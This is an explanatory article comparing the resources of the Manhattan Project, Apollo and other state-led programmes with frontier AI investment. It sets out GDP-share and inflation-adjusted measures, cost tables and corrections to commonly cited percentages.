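# How large state-led research programmes compare with frontier AI development in resources and scale

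## What is being compared, and how is scale measured?

Economists, forecasters and journalists often compare current spending on artificial intelligence (AI) with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon. Both were twentieth-century American examples of state-led research programmes, in which a government sets the goal, provides most of the money and decides how to use the result. People make the comparison partly to convey how large AI spending has become and partly to work out how much larger it could get.

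How AI spending compares with state programmes depends heavily on the measure. In February 2026 Al Jazeera's *Visualising AI spending* put worldwide corporate investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 at $1.6 trillion, against $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250 billion for Apollo, all in 2024 dollars. On those figures, AI investment was more than forty times the cost of the Manhattan Project and about six times that of Apollo. But the American economy was much smaller in the 1960s. In *A new accounting for Apollo*, the space-policy analyst Dreier calculated that spending the same share of the 2019 American economy on the Moon would take $641 billion. The AI total is two and a half times that amount.

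Comparing single years gives a different result. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimated that AI data centres and their equipment took about 0.8% of American output in the first quarter of 2026. That is roughly twice the share that either government programme took in its most expensive year, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The ratios from these different comparisons range from two to more than forty, although the arithmetic is sound in every case.

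### Two programmes and an industry

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 under the US Army Corps of Engineers. Its commander, Leslie Groves, had to build factories before anyone knew which method of making bomb material would work, so he paid for several at once. He built plants to separate uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, reactors to make plutonium at Hanford, Washington, and a laboratory to design the weapons at Los Alamos, New Mexico, as Fehner and Gosling (2012) describe in *The Manhattan Project*. The project spent about $2.2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, found that around 80% of the money went into the plants that produced the uranium and plutonium, and only 4% went to Los Alamos.

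Apollo began in earnest in May 1961, when President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to fund a Moon landing before the end of the decade. NASA, the US space agency, did so in July 1969. The Planetary Society's *Project Apollo* counts six spacecraft that carried twelve astronauts to the surface before the programme ended. Dreier reconstructed the programme's spending from old budget documents and put the total at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, in the dollars of the time. About two thirds of that went to rockets and spacecraft. Contractors did most of the building. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a history of the agency's expansion, counts 376,700 contractor employees on the programme in 1965, when NASA had tens of thousands of civil servants.

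Frontier AI development means the research, computing and staff that go into building the most capable AI systems. The frontier developers are competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that each pay for training runs. No government runs the work as a single programme. A training run is the single long computation that produces an AI model from data. Researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

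Companies also use the hardware that does this arithmetic, called compute, to answer customers' questions once a model is on sale, and they buy it for both purposes together. Most published figures therefore cover the AI build-out, which is all investment in data centres, chips, networks and power for AI. Few isolate the narrower cost of frontier AI development, and some figures are broader than the build-out. Williams (2025), in *16 charts that explain the AI boom*, added up the capital expenditure (spending on assets that last more than a year) of five large technology companies, but cautioned that the total includes Amazon's warehouses and the servers behind Google's search engine.

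### The measures

The most familiar way to compare an old cost with a new one is to convert it into today's prices. Inflation-adjusted dollars are useful for asking what a programme bought, or what it would cost to buy the same thing again, but the result depends heavily on the choice of price index. Dreier used NASA's index for its own projects, which gives heavy weight to aerospace labour and materials, and converted Apollo's $25.8 billion into $264 billion in 2019 dollars. The US Congressional Research Service used the general price index for the whole economy, which multiplies Apollo-era dollars by about five to reach 2008 prices. General prices rose by roughly another fifth by 2019, which brings the same $25.8 billion to about $155 billion. The estimates differ by more than $100 billion because aerospace costs rose faster than other costs. The aerospace index is the right one for planning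 another Moon landing, while the general index is better for asking what else the country could have bought with the money.

With AI the adjustment is awkward for a different reason. Chips improve so quickly that a dollar buys more computing each year. The research organisation Epoch AI, where Juniewicz works, points out that computing equipment is growing faster in real terms than spending on it, while rising building costs mean that data centre construction is growing more slowly than spending.

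A society that wants to know how much it gave up, as opposed to what it got, needs a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The usual version is the peak-year share, which takes a programme's most expensive year:

peak-year share = spending in the year ÷ GDP in the same year

If a hypothetical country with a GDP of $2,000 billion spends $10 billion on a programme in its costliest year, the peak-year share is 10 ÷ 2,000, or 0.5%. Both numbers should be in the prices of that year. *Unit 3 Aggregate demand and the multiplier model*, from the economics textbook CORE Econ, gives this as a general rule for any ratio to GDP. Inflation raises both numbers alike, so it cancels out and nobody has to choose a price index.

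Inflation-adjusted dollars and GDP shares can give very different measures of a project's size. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, calculated that the Manhattan Project's share of GDP in its peak year would equal about $122 billion in the 2025 US economy. Al Jazeera's inflation-adjusted figure for the entire project is less than a third of that. The United States has grown so much richer that the same spending would be a far smaller burden now than it was then. Dreier, quoted in CBS News' *Apollo 11*, calls the GDP method "a statement of economic priority".

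Two mistakes are easy to make with the formula. One is to divide a programme's cumulative cost by a single year's GDP. If the invented country's programme lasts five years and costs $30 billion in all, this gives 1.5%, three times the true peak. The other is to measure spending and GDP over different territories. Williams found that the five technology companies' capital expenditure equalled 1.28% of American GDP in the second quarter of 2025, but he estimated that only 70 to 75% of the money went to the United States, which is between 0.9 and 1% of GDP.

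The choice between peak and total spending depends on whether the comparison is about intensity or sustained effort. The Congressional Research Service put federal research on energy technology from 1974 to 2008 at $118 billion in 2008 dollars, more than the $98 billion it gave for Apollo. In its best-funded year, though, energy research took a quarter of Apollo's share of GDP. The peak year can also depend on the measure used. In Dreier's accounts, Apollo cost slightly more in 1967 than in 1966 in the dollars of the time, while The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, which draws on the same accounts, places the peak in 1966.

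A government programme's spending can also be measured as a share of the government's own budget. Appropriations are the sums a legislature authorises for a year, while outlays are what the government actually pays out in that year, often later than the appropriation, after contracts have been signed. Dreier warns that a widely used NASA table headed "Apollo Program Budget Appropriations" contains only a mixture of requests and contracted sums, not appropriations. A programme's share of outlays shows how high a priority it was for the government, and can distinguish programmes that look identical as a share of GDP. The Congressional Research Service gave the Manhattan Project and Apollo the same peak-year share of GDP, but Apollo took 2.2% of federal outlays in its peak year and the Manhattan Project only 1%, because federal spending was so high during the war. The measure has no direct use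 for private companies' spending on AI unless a government starts to pay for it.

AI spending is also spread over many countries, and for that a share of world output is more suitable:

share of world output = national share × the country's share of world output

If the invented country produces a quarter of the world's output, its programme takes 0.5% × 25%, or 0.125%, of world output in the peak year. If several countries pay for a programme, its share of world output is the sum of theirs. The United States produced a larger part of the world's output in 1944 than it does now, so the same share of national output was a larger share of world output then. The result also depends on how economists convert currencies, because market exchange rates and rates that correct for local prices give the same country noticeably different shares of world output.

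Spending figures can miss a research programme's scarcest resource, which may well be people. The simplest correction is to divide the programme's staff by the national labour force, though "staff" can mean either peak employment or total hires. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that 125,310 people worked on the project at its height in 1944, but that it had made around 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, because workers at the big sites kept quitting or losing their jobs. He put the peak at 0.2% of the American labour force and the total at about 1%. The peak is the better guide to how much labour the project kept from other uses at any one time, and the total to how many people it affected.

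Neither figure is a good measure of the scientific effort, because most of the workforce were builders and plant operators, and Los Alamos and its related sites had a couple of thousand people at most. The share of a country's talent that a programme drew away from other work is the number of specialists on the programme divided by the number in the whole field. This is the hardest of the measures to compute, because it requires deciding who counts as a nuclear physicist or an AI researcher.

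### Past programmes as a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases, chosen for a shared feature, that a forecaster uses to estimate what will happen in a new case. For example, a homeowner can estimate how long a new kitchen will take from how long the last twenty kitchens in the street took, instead of relying on the builder's schedule. This works because there are many past cases and they are similar to the new one. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are only two cases, they are famous because they succeeded, and it is debatable which of their features AI shares.

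The feature chosen for comparison can decide the result. A forecaster who picks urgent government projects gets these two programmes, whose peak-year shares were well below 1% of GDP, while one who picks investment booms gets the American railways of the 1880s, on which spending peaked at about 6% of the economy, according to an estimate by Paul Kedrosky that Williams cites. This more than tenfold difference is far larger than any in the dispute over price indices. The Congressional Research Service faced the same difficulty in 2009, when some politicians wanted a Manhattan Project for energy. Its analysts could easily say how much money would match the old programmes, but they doubted how far the analogy went beyond money, because the government had been the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, whereas new energy technology would have to sell on the market. Most AI products also have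 to sell on the market.

Forecasters use past state-led research programmes to judge how far AI spending can grow, how large a national AI project could be, and whether a government will lead one. A national AI project here means a hypothetical project in which a government directs the building of an advanced AI system and acquires it.

Forecasters use the programmes to set a ceiling on spending growth, the most they assume anyone would pay. The wiki entry *Manhattan Project* reproduces a discussion of a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, under which a single training run might cost $100 billion by 2040. The writer checked whether this was plausible by comparing it with the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project took at its height, which came to about the same amount. Such a precedent shows that a country was once willing to pay that much, but it doesn't rule out someone paying more,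 especially investors who expect a profit.

Berg and Ho used the same precedent differently. They assumed a national AI project with a budget equal to the earlier programmes' shares of GDP, then calculated how much computing it could buy. A reader who prefers another budget can substitute it and redo the calculation.

The two programmes are least useful for predicting whether a government will lead such a project, because their shares of GDP measure what a government spent after it had decided to go ahead. Estimating that probability would also require cases in which a government saw a powerful new technology coming and left it to private companies or funded it modestly. Berg and Ho do not make this prediction. They assume that the money and political support will be available, and study the chips and electricity.

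## How much of national output did the Manhattan Project and Apollo take?

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American GDP in their most expensive years. Deborah Stine's 2009 comparison for the Congressional Research Service gives that figure for both, and it holds up when checked, even though she put the Manhattan Project's peak in the wrong year. Other published percentages range from under 0.2% to 1% for the Manhattan Project and from 0.5% to 0.8% for Apollo. They differ mostly because people divided different amounts of money by different totals, and the cost records are good enough to work out which amounts and totals they used.

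### The Manhattan Project's costs

Nuclear research was cheap before the Army took it over. In a longer history of the project, Wellerstein estimates that the US government spent a total of around $15 million on nuclear fission between 1939 and 1941. In 1944 the Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day, or the same amount every six days.

At that rate, the project cost about $915 million in 1944. Spending in the other years is harder to separate. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which takes its figures from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, gives a total of $1.89 billion to the end of 1945. That leaves about $975 million for 1942, 1943 and 1945 together. Statista's *Monthly expenditure of the Manhattan Project from August 1942 to December 1946* (2023) gives a total of $2.19 billion to the end of 1946, so spending in 1946 was roughly $300 million.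 Monthly spending peaked in the middle of 1944 and fell through 1945.

The Manhattan Project had no public budget. Stine says that in February 1944 the leaders of Congress in effect gave War Department officials a blank cheque, while knowing almost nothing about the work. Historians therefore rely on the Army's spending records, which are more detailed by site than by year. The table below gives Hewlett and Anderson's costs to the end of 1945, with the shares Wellerstein calculated from them. Hewlett and Anderson did not define "plant", but it probably means construction and other one-off costs, as opposed to running costs such as wages and electricity.

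| Site or item | Cost to end of 1945 | Share of total | Part spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all facilities | $1,188 million | 63% | 74% |
| of which the K-25 uranium plant | $512 million | 27% | 89% |
| of which the Y-12 uranium plant | $478 million | 25% | 63% |
| Hanford plutonium works | $390 million | 21% | 87% |
| Raw and special materials | $103 million | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos laboratory | $74 million | 4% | 50% |
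| Other research, overhead and heavy water | $134 million | 7% | 76% |
| Total | $1,890 million | 100% | 73% |

Oak Ridge was so expensive because uranium isotopes are hard to separate. A uranium bomb needs fairly pure uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the other main isotope, so engineers had to separate the two by a tiny difference in mass. K-25 did this by forcing uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster, and Y-12 used powerful magnets. The Army had paid for the two plants as rivals, but engineers eventually ran them in sequence, after a smaller plant that used heat. According to Wellerstein, the heat-based plant raised the proportion of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%, K-25 raised it to 23%, and Y-12 to an average of 84%.

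By August 1945 this system had produced the material for a test device, the two bombs the United States dropped on Japan, and a fourth it did not use. Brookings divides the cost up to that month by four and gets $5 billion per bomb in 1996 dollars. That average is a poor guide to what another bomb would have cost, because nearly three quarters of the money went into plants that could keep producing.

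All these totals exclude the aircraft that carried the bombs. By Wellerstein's figures, the B-29 bomber cost about $3 billion to develop and build, more than the bomb project itself. Few people would charge the whole fleet to the Manhattan Project, because most B-29s flew ordinary bombing missions. But much of the disagreement over Apollo's cost comes from the same question of how much supporting equipment to count as part of a programme.

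### From $148 million to $2.2 billion

The Manhattan Project's first cost estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Stine compares this with a final cost of $2.2 billion, fifteen times as much. The final figure includes spending through the end of 1946, but 1944 alone cost six times the original three-year estimate.

Much of the increase came early, and the few people who knew about the project were aware of it. By the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who ran American wartime research, were recommending a $400 million effort with several uranium plants and at least one large reactor. President Franklin D. Roosevelt approved it. In June 1942 Bush and Conant had expected weapons by 1944. By December, Wellerstein reports, they expected six bombs in the first half of 1945, which was also too optimistic.

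The final cost was still more than five times what Roosevelt had approved, partly because of haste. *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb* (Gosling, 1999) describes how the project skipped the pilot plants in which engineers normally test a process before building it at full size, and then faced shutdowns and constant repairs in the production plants. A slower programme might have cost less, but it would not have produced a bomb before the war ended.

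The Manhattan Project eventually took 0.4% of GDP, but the US government approved a much smaller sum in 1942 and kept paying as the cost rose. Comparisons with AI usually leave this out because they start from the final cost.

### Apollo's costs

Apollo had a public budget and detailed accounts, yet there are two widely used totals for it, $19.4 billion and $25.8 billion, both in the dollars of the time. Stine used the lower one. It comes from a table in Richard Orloff's *Apollo by the Numbers*, a NASA reference work, which gives these amounts for each fiscal year in billions of dollars (a fiscal year then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1966 began in July 1965):

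| 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.62 | 2.27 | 2.61 | 2.97 | 2.92 | 2.56 | 2.03 | 1.69 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Apollo spending in 1960 and 1961 was only about $1 million. By the time Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, the annual budget had fallen by almost a third from its peak.

Apollo's largest item was the Saturn V, the rocket that sent the astronauts to the Moon, at $6.4 billion, or a third of the total. The command and service modules, which housed the crew and carried the main engine, cost $3.7 billion. The lunar modules, which took two astronauts down to the surface, cost $2.2 billion. Mission operations cost $1.6 billion, and many smaller items made up the remaining $5.5 billion. Most of the money went on hardware, as it went on plant in the Manhattan Project, but NASA used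 up most of its hardware in flight, while the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford stayed in service after the war.

Stine knew that NASA had also published a higher total, $25.4 billion, without explaining how it reached that figure. She suggested that some analysts counted related programmes, such as the Skylab space station and the 1975 joint flight with the Soviet Union. Dreier's reconstruction, the source of the $25.8 billion total, suggests a simpler explanation, because about $5.2 billion of that total paid for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. The programme's direct costs were $20.6 billion, close to Orloff's total. The rest of the gap may come from the quality of Orloff's table, which Dreier criticised for mixing budget requests with contracted sums.

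The larger total is the better measure of what Apollo took from the economy, since the Moon landings needed the launch pads and the NASA engineers as much as the rockets. It is also closer in coverage to the Manhattan Project's total, which includes buildings and government overhead. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts the programme at just over $300 billion in today's money and, separately, the 21 robotic missions that NASA sent to the Moon beforehand at about $12 billion. There is a good case for adding the robotic missions to the total, since some of them tested whether the surface would bear a spacecraft's weight, but they would increase it by only about 4%.

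Apollo spread its spending over a much longer period than the Manhattan Project. Its peak year accounted for about 15% of its total cost in Orloff's series, while 1944 accounted for about 42% of the Manhattan Project's. Apollo's budget stayed above 0.2% of GDP every year from 1964 to 1969, whereas the Manhattan Project's can have done so for three years at most. Apollo was therefore the larger commitment over time, although the two programmes look the same size at their peaks. Stine's averages support this, at $7 billion a year for Apollo and $4 billion for the Manhattan Project in 2008 dollars.

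### Checking the figure of 0.4%

For the Manhattan Project the check is simple. *20th Century Defense Spending*, a set of historical budget data, lists American GDP in 1944 as $224.4 billion. Dividing the year's spending by that gives

$0.915 billion ÷ $224.4 billion = 0.41%.

A note in Stine's comparison, however, places the peak in 1946, when the war was over and the workforce was shrinking. Hewlett and Anderson's totals rule that out. Spending reached $1.89 billion by the end of 1945 and about $2.19 billion by the end of 1946, so 1946 accounted for only about $300 million, a third of the figure for 1944. Brookings, using the same official history, gives 1944 as the year of highest spending.

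The date also doesn't fit if Stine meant fiscal year 1946, which began in July 1945, when the plants were still running at full capacity. Brookings' total up to August 1945 converts to about $1.75 billion in dollars of the time, which leaves about $440 million for the following sixteen months. Adding July and August at the full 1944 rate brings the sum to about $600 million, whereas a peak of 0.4% of GDP would have required $900 million.

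Stine's own percentages also suggest an earlier year. She found that the project took 1.0% of federal outlays and 0.4% of GDP in the same year, which means the government was spending about 40% of GDP. Federal spending was that high during the war. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending* shows that defence alone took more than 40% of GDP in 1943 and 1944. In fiscal 1946, all federal spending was only about a quarter of GDP, so 1.0% of outlays would have been about 0.25% of GDP. The date in the note looks like a mistake, and the percentages are sound.

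Apollo's figure is easier to reproduce. GDP in fiscal 1966 was about $760 billion and federal outlays were about $135 billion, so Apollo's $3.0 billion was 0.4% of GDP and 2.2% of outlays, which matches Stine's figures. However, the $3.0 billion leaves out most of the facilities, salaries and overhead that Dreier includes. Dreier's latest figures put the peak year at roughly $42 billion in today's money, or 14% of the programme's total. The same share of the unadjusted total of $25.8 billion is about $3.6 billion, or just under 0.5% of GDP. This is approximate because adjusting for inflation gives the earlier years more weight, but it suggests that Stine's figure for Apollo is slightly low.

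Wartime growth makes the Manhattan Project's share of GDP look smaller. US GDP, unadjusted for inflation, more than doubled between 1940 and 1944, largely because the government was buying so many weapons. The $915 million that the project spent in 1944 would have been 0.9% of GDP in 1940. The peak-year share is still the right measure of what the project took from the economy at the time.

### Where the other percentages come from

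The figures of 0.9% and 1% for the Manhattan Project almost certainly come from dividing its whole cost by a single year's GDP. The wartime cost of $2.0 billion is 0.89% of 1944 GDP, and the full $2.2 billion is 0.98%. Nearly all the wartime money was spent over about three years, so these figures are more than double the project's true peak share of GDP in a single year. The 1% figure has long been repeated, and the researcher Ryan Carey used it in a forecast of AI spending. A consistent comparison with AI would also divide three years of investment by one year's GDP. The 1% figure is also easy to confuse with the project's share of federal outlays, which was in fact 1.0%.

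Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost* divides the project's cost by total American GDP for 1942 to 1946 and gets 0.18%. That is a reasonable estimate of the average share over the period, but it understates the share at the project's peak, because it includes most of 1942, when the project had barely started, and all of 1946, when it was winding down.

Estimates of Apollo's share of GDP usually differ because they use different numerators. Many writers use NASA's whole budget, which also paid for satellites, planetary probes, aircraft research and the Gemini flights that trained astronauts for the Moon. Stine gives NASA's total funding in fiscal 1966 as $4.5 billion, which is 0.6% of GDP and 50% more than Apollo's part of that funding.

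Even $4.5 billion is low for the whole agency, since it matches what Congress appropriated in 1966 for NASA's research and development alone. With construction and administration, the appropriation was about $5.2 billion, or 0.7% of GDP. NASA's outlays were higher, at about $5.9 billion, because the agency was paying bills on contracts signed in earlier years. The 0.8% figure comes from these outlays, as does the common statement that the Moon programme took more than 4% of the federal budget. NASA as a whole took 4.4% of federal outlays in 1966, and Apollo accounted for half of that.

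A writer who reports NASA's total spending as Apollo's can raise Apollo's peak from 0.4% to 0.8% of GDP, even with correct arithmetic. The higher figures are partly defensible, since some of NASA's other work, above all Gemini, existed mainly to make the landings possible. But Gemini cost only about $1.3 billion over its whole life, far too little to justify counting all of NASA's spending as Apollo's.

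Dividing total cost by a single year's GDP would distort Apollo's share of national output more than the Manhattan Project's, because Apollo lasted much longer. Apollo's $25.8 billion total equals 3.4% of 1966 GDP. That figure seldom appears in print, perhaps because it looks implausible, whereas the equivalent 1% for the Manhattan Project looks plausible.

### Shares of world output

The data for converting the peaks to shares of world output are weaker. The long-run estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison, which correct for differences in prices between countries, imply that the United States produced about a third of the world's output in 1944 and about a quarter in 1966. The earlier share is very uncertain, because much of the world kept no usable accounts during the war. On these estimates the peaks were:

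Manhattan Project: 0.41% × 33% = 0.14% of world output

Apollo: 0.4% to 0.5% × 25% = 0.10% to 0.12% of world output

Market exchange rates give higher shares of world output, since they make poorer countries' economies look smaller. At these rates, the United States produced nearly two fifths of world output in 1966, and Apollo took between 0.15% and 0.18% at its peak. Almost no market rates exist for 1944 because governments had fixed or suspended most currency trading. If the United States produced as much as half of world output that year, as some accounts of the period suggest, the Manhattan Project took about 0.2%.

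A comparison with AI has to use the same kind of exchange rate on both sides and account for whose spending is counted. A worldwide total for AI includes every company and country developing it, whereas these shares cover only American spending. The Soviet Union was paying for its own Moon programme in 1966, so a figure covering both programmes would be higher than Apollo's alone.

The peak-year shares that include buildings and overhead are the best figures to compare with a single year of US AI spending, because AI investment totals include data centres as well as chips. These shares are 0.4% of national output for the Manhattan Project and just under 0.5% for Apollo. Stine's figure of 0.4% for Apollo is better documented and can be used instead, and the difference is too small to affect most arguments.

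| Programme | Figure | Basis | Use beside a year of AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% of GDP | About $0.9 billion spent in 1944, over that year's GDP | Best suited |
| Manhattan Project | 0.9% to 1% of GDP | Whole cost of $2.0 to $2.2 billion, over GDP in 1944 | Only against about three years of AI spending added together |
| Manhattan Project | 0.18% of GDP | Whole cost, over five years' GDP | Only against a multi-year average |
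| Manhattan Project | 1.0% of federal outlays | Peak-year spending, over all federal spending | Unsuitable for private investment |
| Manhattan Project | About 0.14% of world output | Peak-year share times a third | For worldwide AI totals, with caution |
| Apollo | Just under 0.5% of GDP | About $3.6 billion in the peak year, including facilities and overhead | Best suited, though approximate |
| Apollo | 0.4% of GDP | $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966, mostly direct costs | Good substitute, slightly low |
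| All of NASA | 0.6% to 0.7% of GDP | $4.5 billion for research and development, or $5.2 billion in total appropriations | Too broad |
| All of NASA | 0.8% of GDP | $5.9 billion in outlays | Too broad |
| Apollo | 2.2% of federal outlays | $3.0 billion, over all federal spending | Unsuitable for private investment |
| Apollo | 0.10% to 0.18% of world output | Peak-year share times a quarter to two fifths | For worldwide AI totals, with matching exchange rates |

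## Which other programmes belong in the comparison?

Very few state-led research programmes have cost 0.4% or 0.5% of a country's GDP in a year, as the Manhattan Project and Apollo did. The largest scientific instruments of recent decades cost about a hundredth of that share. Nearly all the programmes that matched or exceeded the Manhattan Project and Apollo made weapons, and some spent far more on production than on research.

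The table lists a dozen programmes in rough order. Few governments published yearly accounts, so many of the shares are averages over a programme's life. Apollo's average was about 0.2%, less than half its peak-year share, so doubling the other averages gives a rough idea of their peaks.

| Programme | Years | Cost in the money of the time | Share of GDP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic project | 1945–1949 | Unknown | Perhaps 1% | Illustrative calculation |
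| China's nuclear weapons | 1955–1964 | 10.7 billion yuan | About 0.9% | Average |
| B-29 bomber | 1940–1945 | $3 billion | 0.4% to 0.7% | Estimated peak |
| US Atomic Energy Commission | Mid-1950s | $2 billion a year | About 0.4% | Single year |
| SAGE air-defence system | 1951–1963 | $8 to 12 billion | 0.13% to 0.19% | Average |
| US energy research | 1974–2008 | $118 billion in 2008 dollars | 0.1% | Peak, in 1980 |
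| Atlas missile | 1951–1966 | About $7 billion | 0.08% | Average |
| Operation Warp Speed | 2020 | About $18 billion | 0.08% | Single year |
| Polaris missile, development | 1956–1962 | $2.3 billion | 0.06% | Average |
| Large Hadron Collider | 1994–2008 | About $5 billion | Under 0.01% of members' GDP | Upper limit |
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | About $3 billion | 0.004% | Peak |
| ITER fusion reactor | Since 2006 | Over €20 billion, projected | Under 0.01% of members' GDP | Average |

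### Bombers, radar and missiles

Peak annual spending on the B-29 was probably at least as large a share of GDP as peak spending on the Manhattan Project. If between a third and a half of the bomber's $3 billion cost was spent in one year, that spending equalled 0.4% to 0.7% of GDP. But most of the money went on building nearly 4,000 aircraft. The Army could have had a working B-29 for a small part of the total cost, whereas the Manhattan Project needed its huge plants to make even one bomb. The B-29 was therefore a much smaller research programme.

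SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, is harder to leave out. It connected radar stations across North America to about two dozen computer centres, which tracked aircraft and directed fighters towards any Soviet bombers. Its average share over thirteen years was close to Apollo's over fourteen. It is also the only programme in the table whose main product was a computer system, yet it seldom appears in comparisons with AI. SAGE had no triumph like the Moon landing, and by the time the network was complete, the Soviet Union had ballistic missiles, which SAGE could not stop.

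The United States developed its missiles in several parallel programmes. Atlas, its first intercontinental missile, cost $2.4 billion to develop and about three times that in total. The three versions of Polaris, which submarines could fire from underwater, cost about $2.3 billion. Brookings' *50 Facts About U.S. Nuclear Weapons* puts the cost of launch pads and silos for intercontinental missiles at nearly $14 billion between 1957 and 1964, in 1996 dollars. Atlas and Polaris each took less than 0.1% of GDP on average. Around 1960, the whole missile effort, including the overlapping Titan and Minuteman programmes, may have matched Apollo's share of GDP, but that is a guess, because the accounts do not cleanly separate developing missiles from buying them.

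### Civilian research

Big civilian projects are small by these standards. *Large Nondefense R&D Projects in the Budget* (Moore and Webre, 1991), a paper for the US Congressional Budget Office, lists 80 large projects and facilities. By 1991 they took just over 15% of the $28 billion in federal spending on civilian research and development. That is about $4.3 billion, or 0.07% of GDP, and the three largest projects took 0.04% of GDP. At its peak, Apollo alone had taken about six times the GDP share of all 80 projects.

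The best-known scientific projects since then were smaller still. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, cost the US government a little over $400 million in its most expensive year. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent around $1 billion a year in total while it built the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre tunnel. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is the most expensive of the three. The US Department of Energy once put its cost at $65 billion, a figure the ITER organisation disputes. Spread over thirty years, even that would be a tiny fraction of the economic output of ITER's members, which include the European Union, China and the United States. The Human Genome Project changed biology with a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, so a programme's share of GDP is a poor guide to its importance.

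Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, came closer to the scale of the older programmes. It committed about $18 billion in 2020, much of it to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Its managers backed several methods at once to save time, as Groves had done with his uranium plants. The government was the customer, as it had been for the bomb, but private companies owned the vaccines and later sold them around the world.

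The Congressional Research Service found that American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis cost as much in an average year between 1975 and 1980 as Apollo had, after adjusting for inflation, although the economy was larger by then. Apollo also had one clear goal, whereas no single achievement could have completed the energy programme. Its researchers had to find a variety of fuels, make them profitable and protect the environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted.

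### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after making the project an urgent priority. Nobody can say with confidence what it cost, because planners set prices, prisoners did much of the building, and the government kept the budget secret. Converting roubles to dollars at the official rate gives a number with little meaning.

A rough calculation at least gives the order of magnitude. Suppose the Soviet project needed the same labour and materials as the Manhattan Project, or about $2 billion worth at wartime American prices, spread evenly over 1946 to 1949. Maddison's estimates put Soviet output in those years at between a fifth and just over a quarter of American output in 1944, or roughly $45 to $60 billion. Then

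$0.5 billion ÷ $45 to 60 billion = 0.8% to 1.1% of GDP a year.

The assumption of equal cost could be wrong in either direction. Spies had given the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, which saved some false starts, but the country also had to find uranium and build a new industry after the war had wrecked it. The true share could easily be half or double this estimate.

China's figures are a little better. The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai estimated that its nuclear weapons programme cost 10.7 billion yuan from 1955 to the first test in 1964. China's official GDP over those ten years totalled about 1,230 billion yuan, so the programme averaged 0.9% of GDP, not counting the additional cost of the missile programme. Both numbers are shaky, because officials falsified output on a vast scale during the Great Leap Forward and the state set the prices of equipment and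 almost everything else.

If these estimates are anywhere near right, two much poorer countries devoted a larger share of output to the bomb than the United States did. A bomb has a minimum cost however small the country's economy is, so the peak-year share depends on the size of the economy as well as the country's determination. The American figure of 0.4% of GDP is not a limit on what a government will pay.

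### Did nuclear weapons take 4.5% of GDP?

Postwar American spending on nuclear weapons sometimes appears beside the Manhattan Project in comparisons, with a much larger figure. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, put it at 4.5% of GDP for several years after the war, but only in a note, and he based his forecast on a lower figure. His source was *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, which said that nuclear weapons averaged 30% of defence spending from 1947 to 1952 and that defence took 15% of GDP in 1952. Multiplying the two gives 4.5%.

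The 30% is an average over six years, but the 15% comes from the most expensive of those years. The Korean War began in June 1950, and defence spending more than tripled in two years. The table below applies the 30% to each fiscal year separately, using defence shares from the US government's historical budget tables. The 1952 share in those tables is slightly lower, at about 13%, partly because the fiscal year ended in June.

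| Fiscal year | Defence as share of GDP | 30% of that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| 1948 | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 1949 | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| 1950 | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 1951 | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| 1952 | 12.9% | 3.9% |
| Average | 6.5% | 1.9% |

No year reaches 4.5%, and the average is less than half that. The figure for 1952 is probably still too high, because much of the new money paid for conventional fighting in Korea. Finding the true yearly figures would require knowing how much of each year's defence budget was nuclear, which the government did not track.

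Even the 1.9% figure covers much more than the Manhattan Project's 0.4%. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz, 1998) reported a four-year study that tried to add up all US spending on nuclear weapons. The total from 1940 to 1996 was almost $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars, or 29% of all military spending. Adding the future cost of waste and dismantling brings it to $5.8 trillion. In a later summary, Schwartz attributed only 7% of this to developing, testing and building the bombs and warheads, 56% to the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carried them, and most of the rest to command systems and defences against attack.

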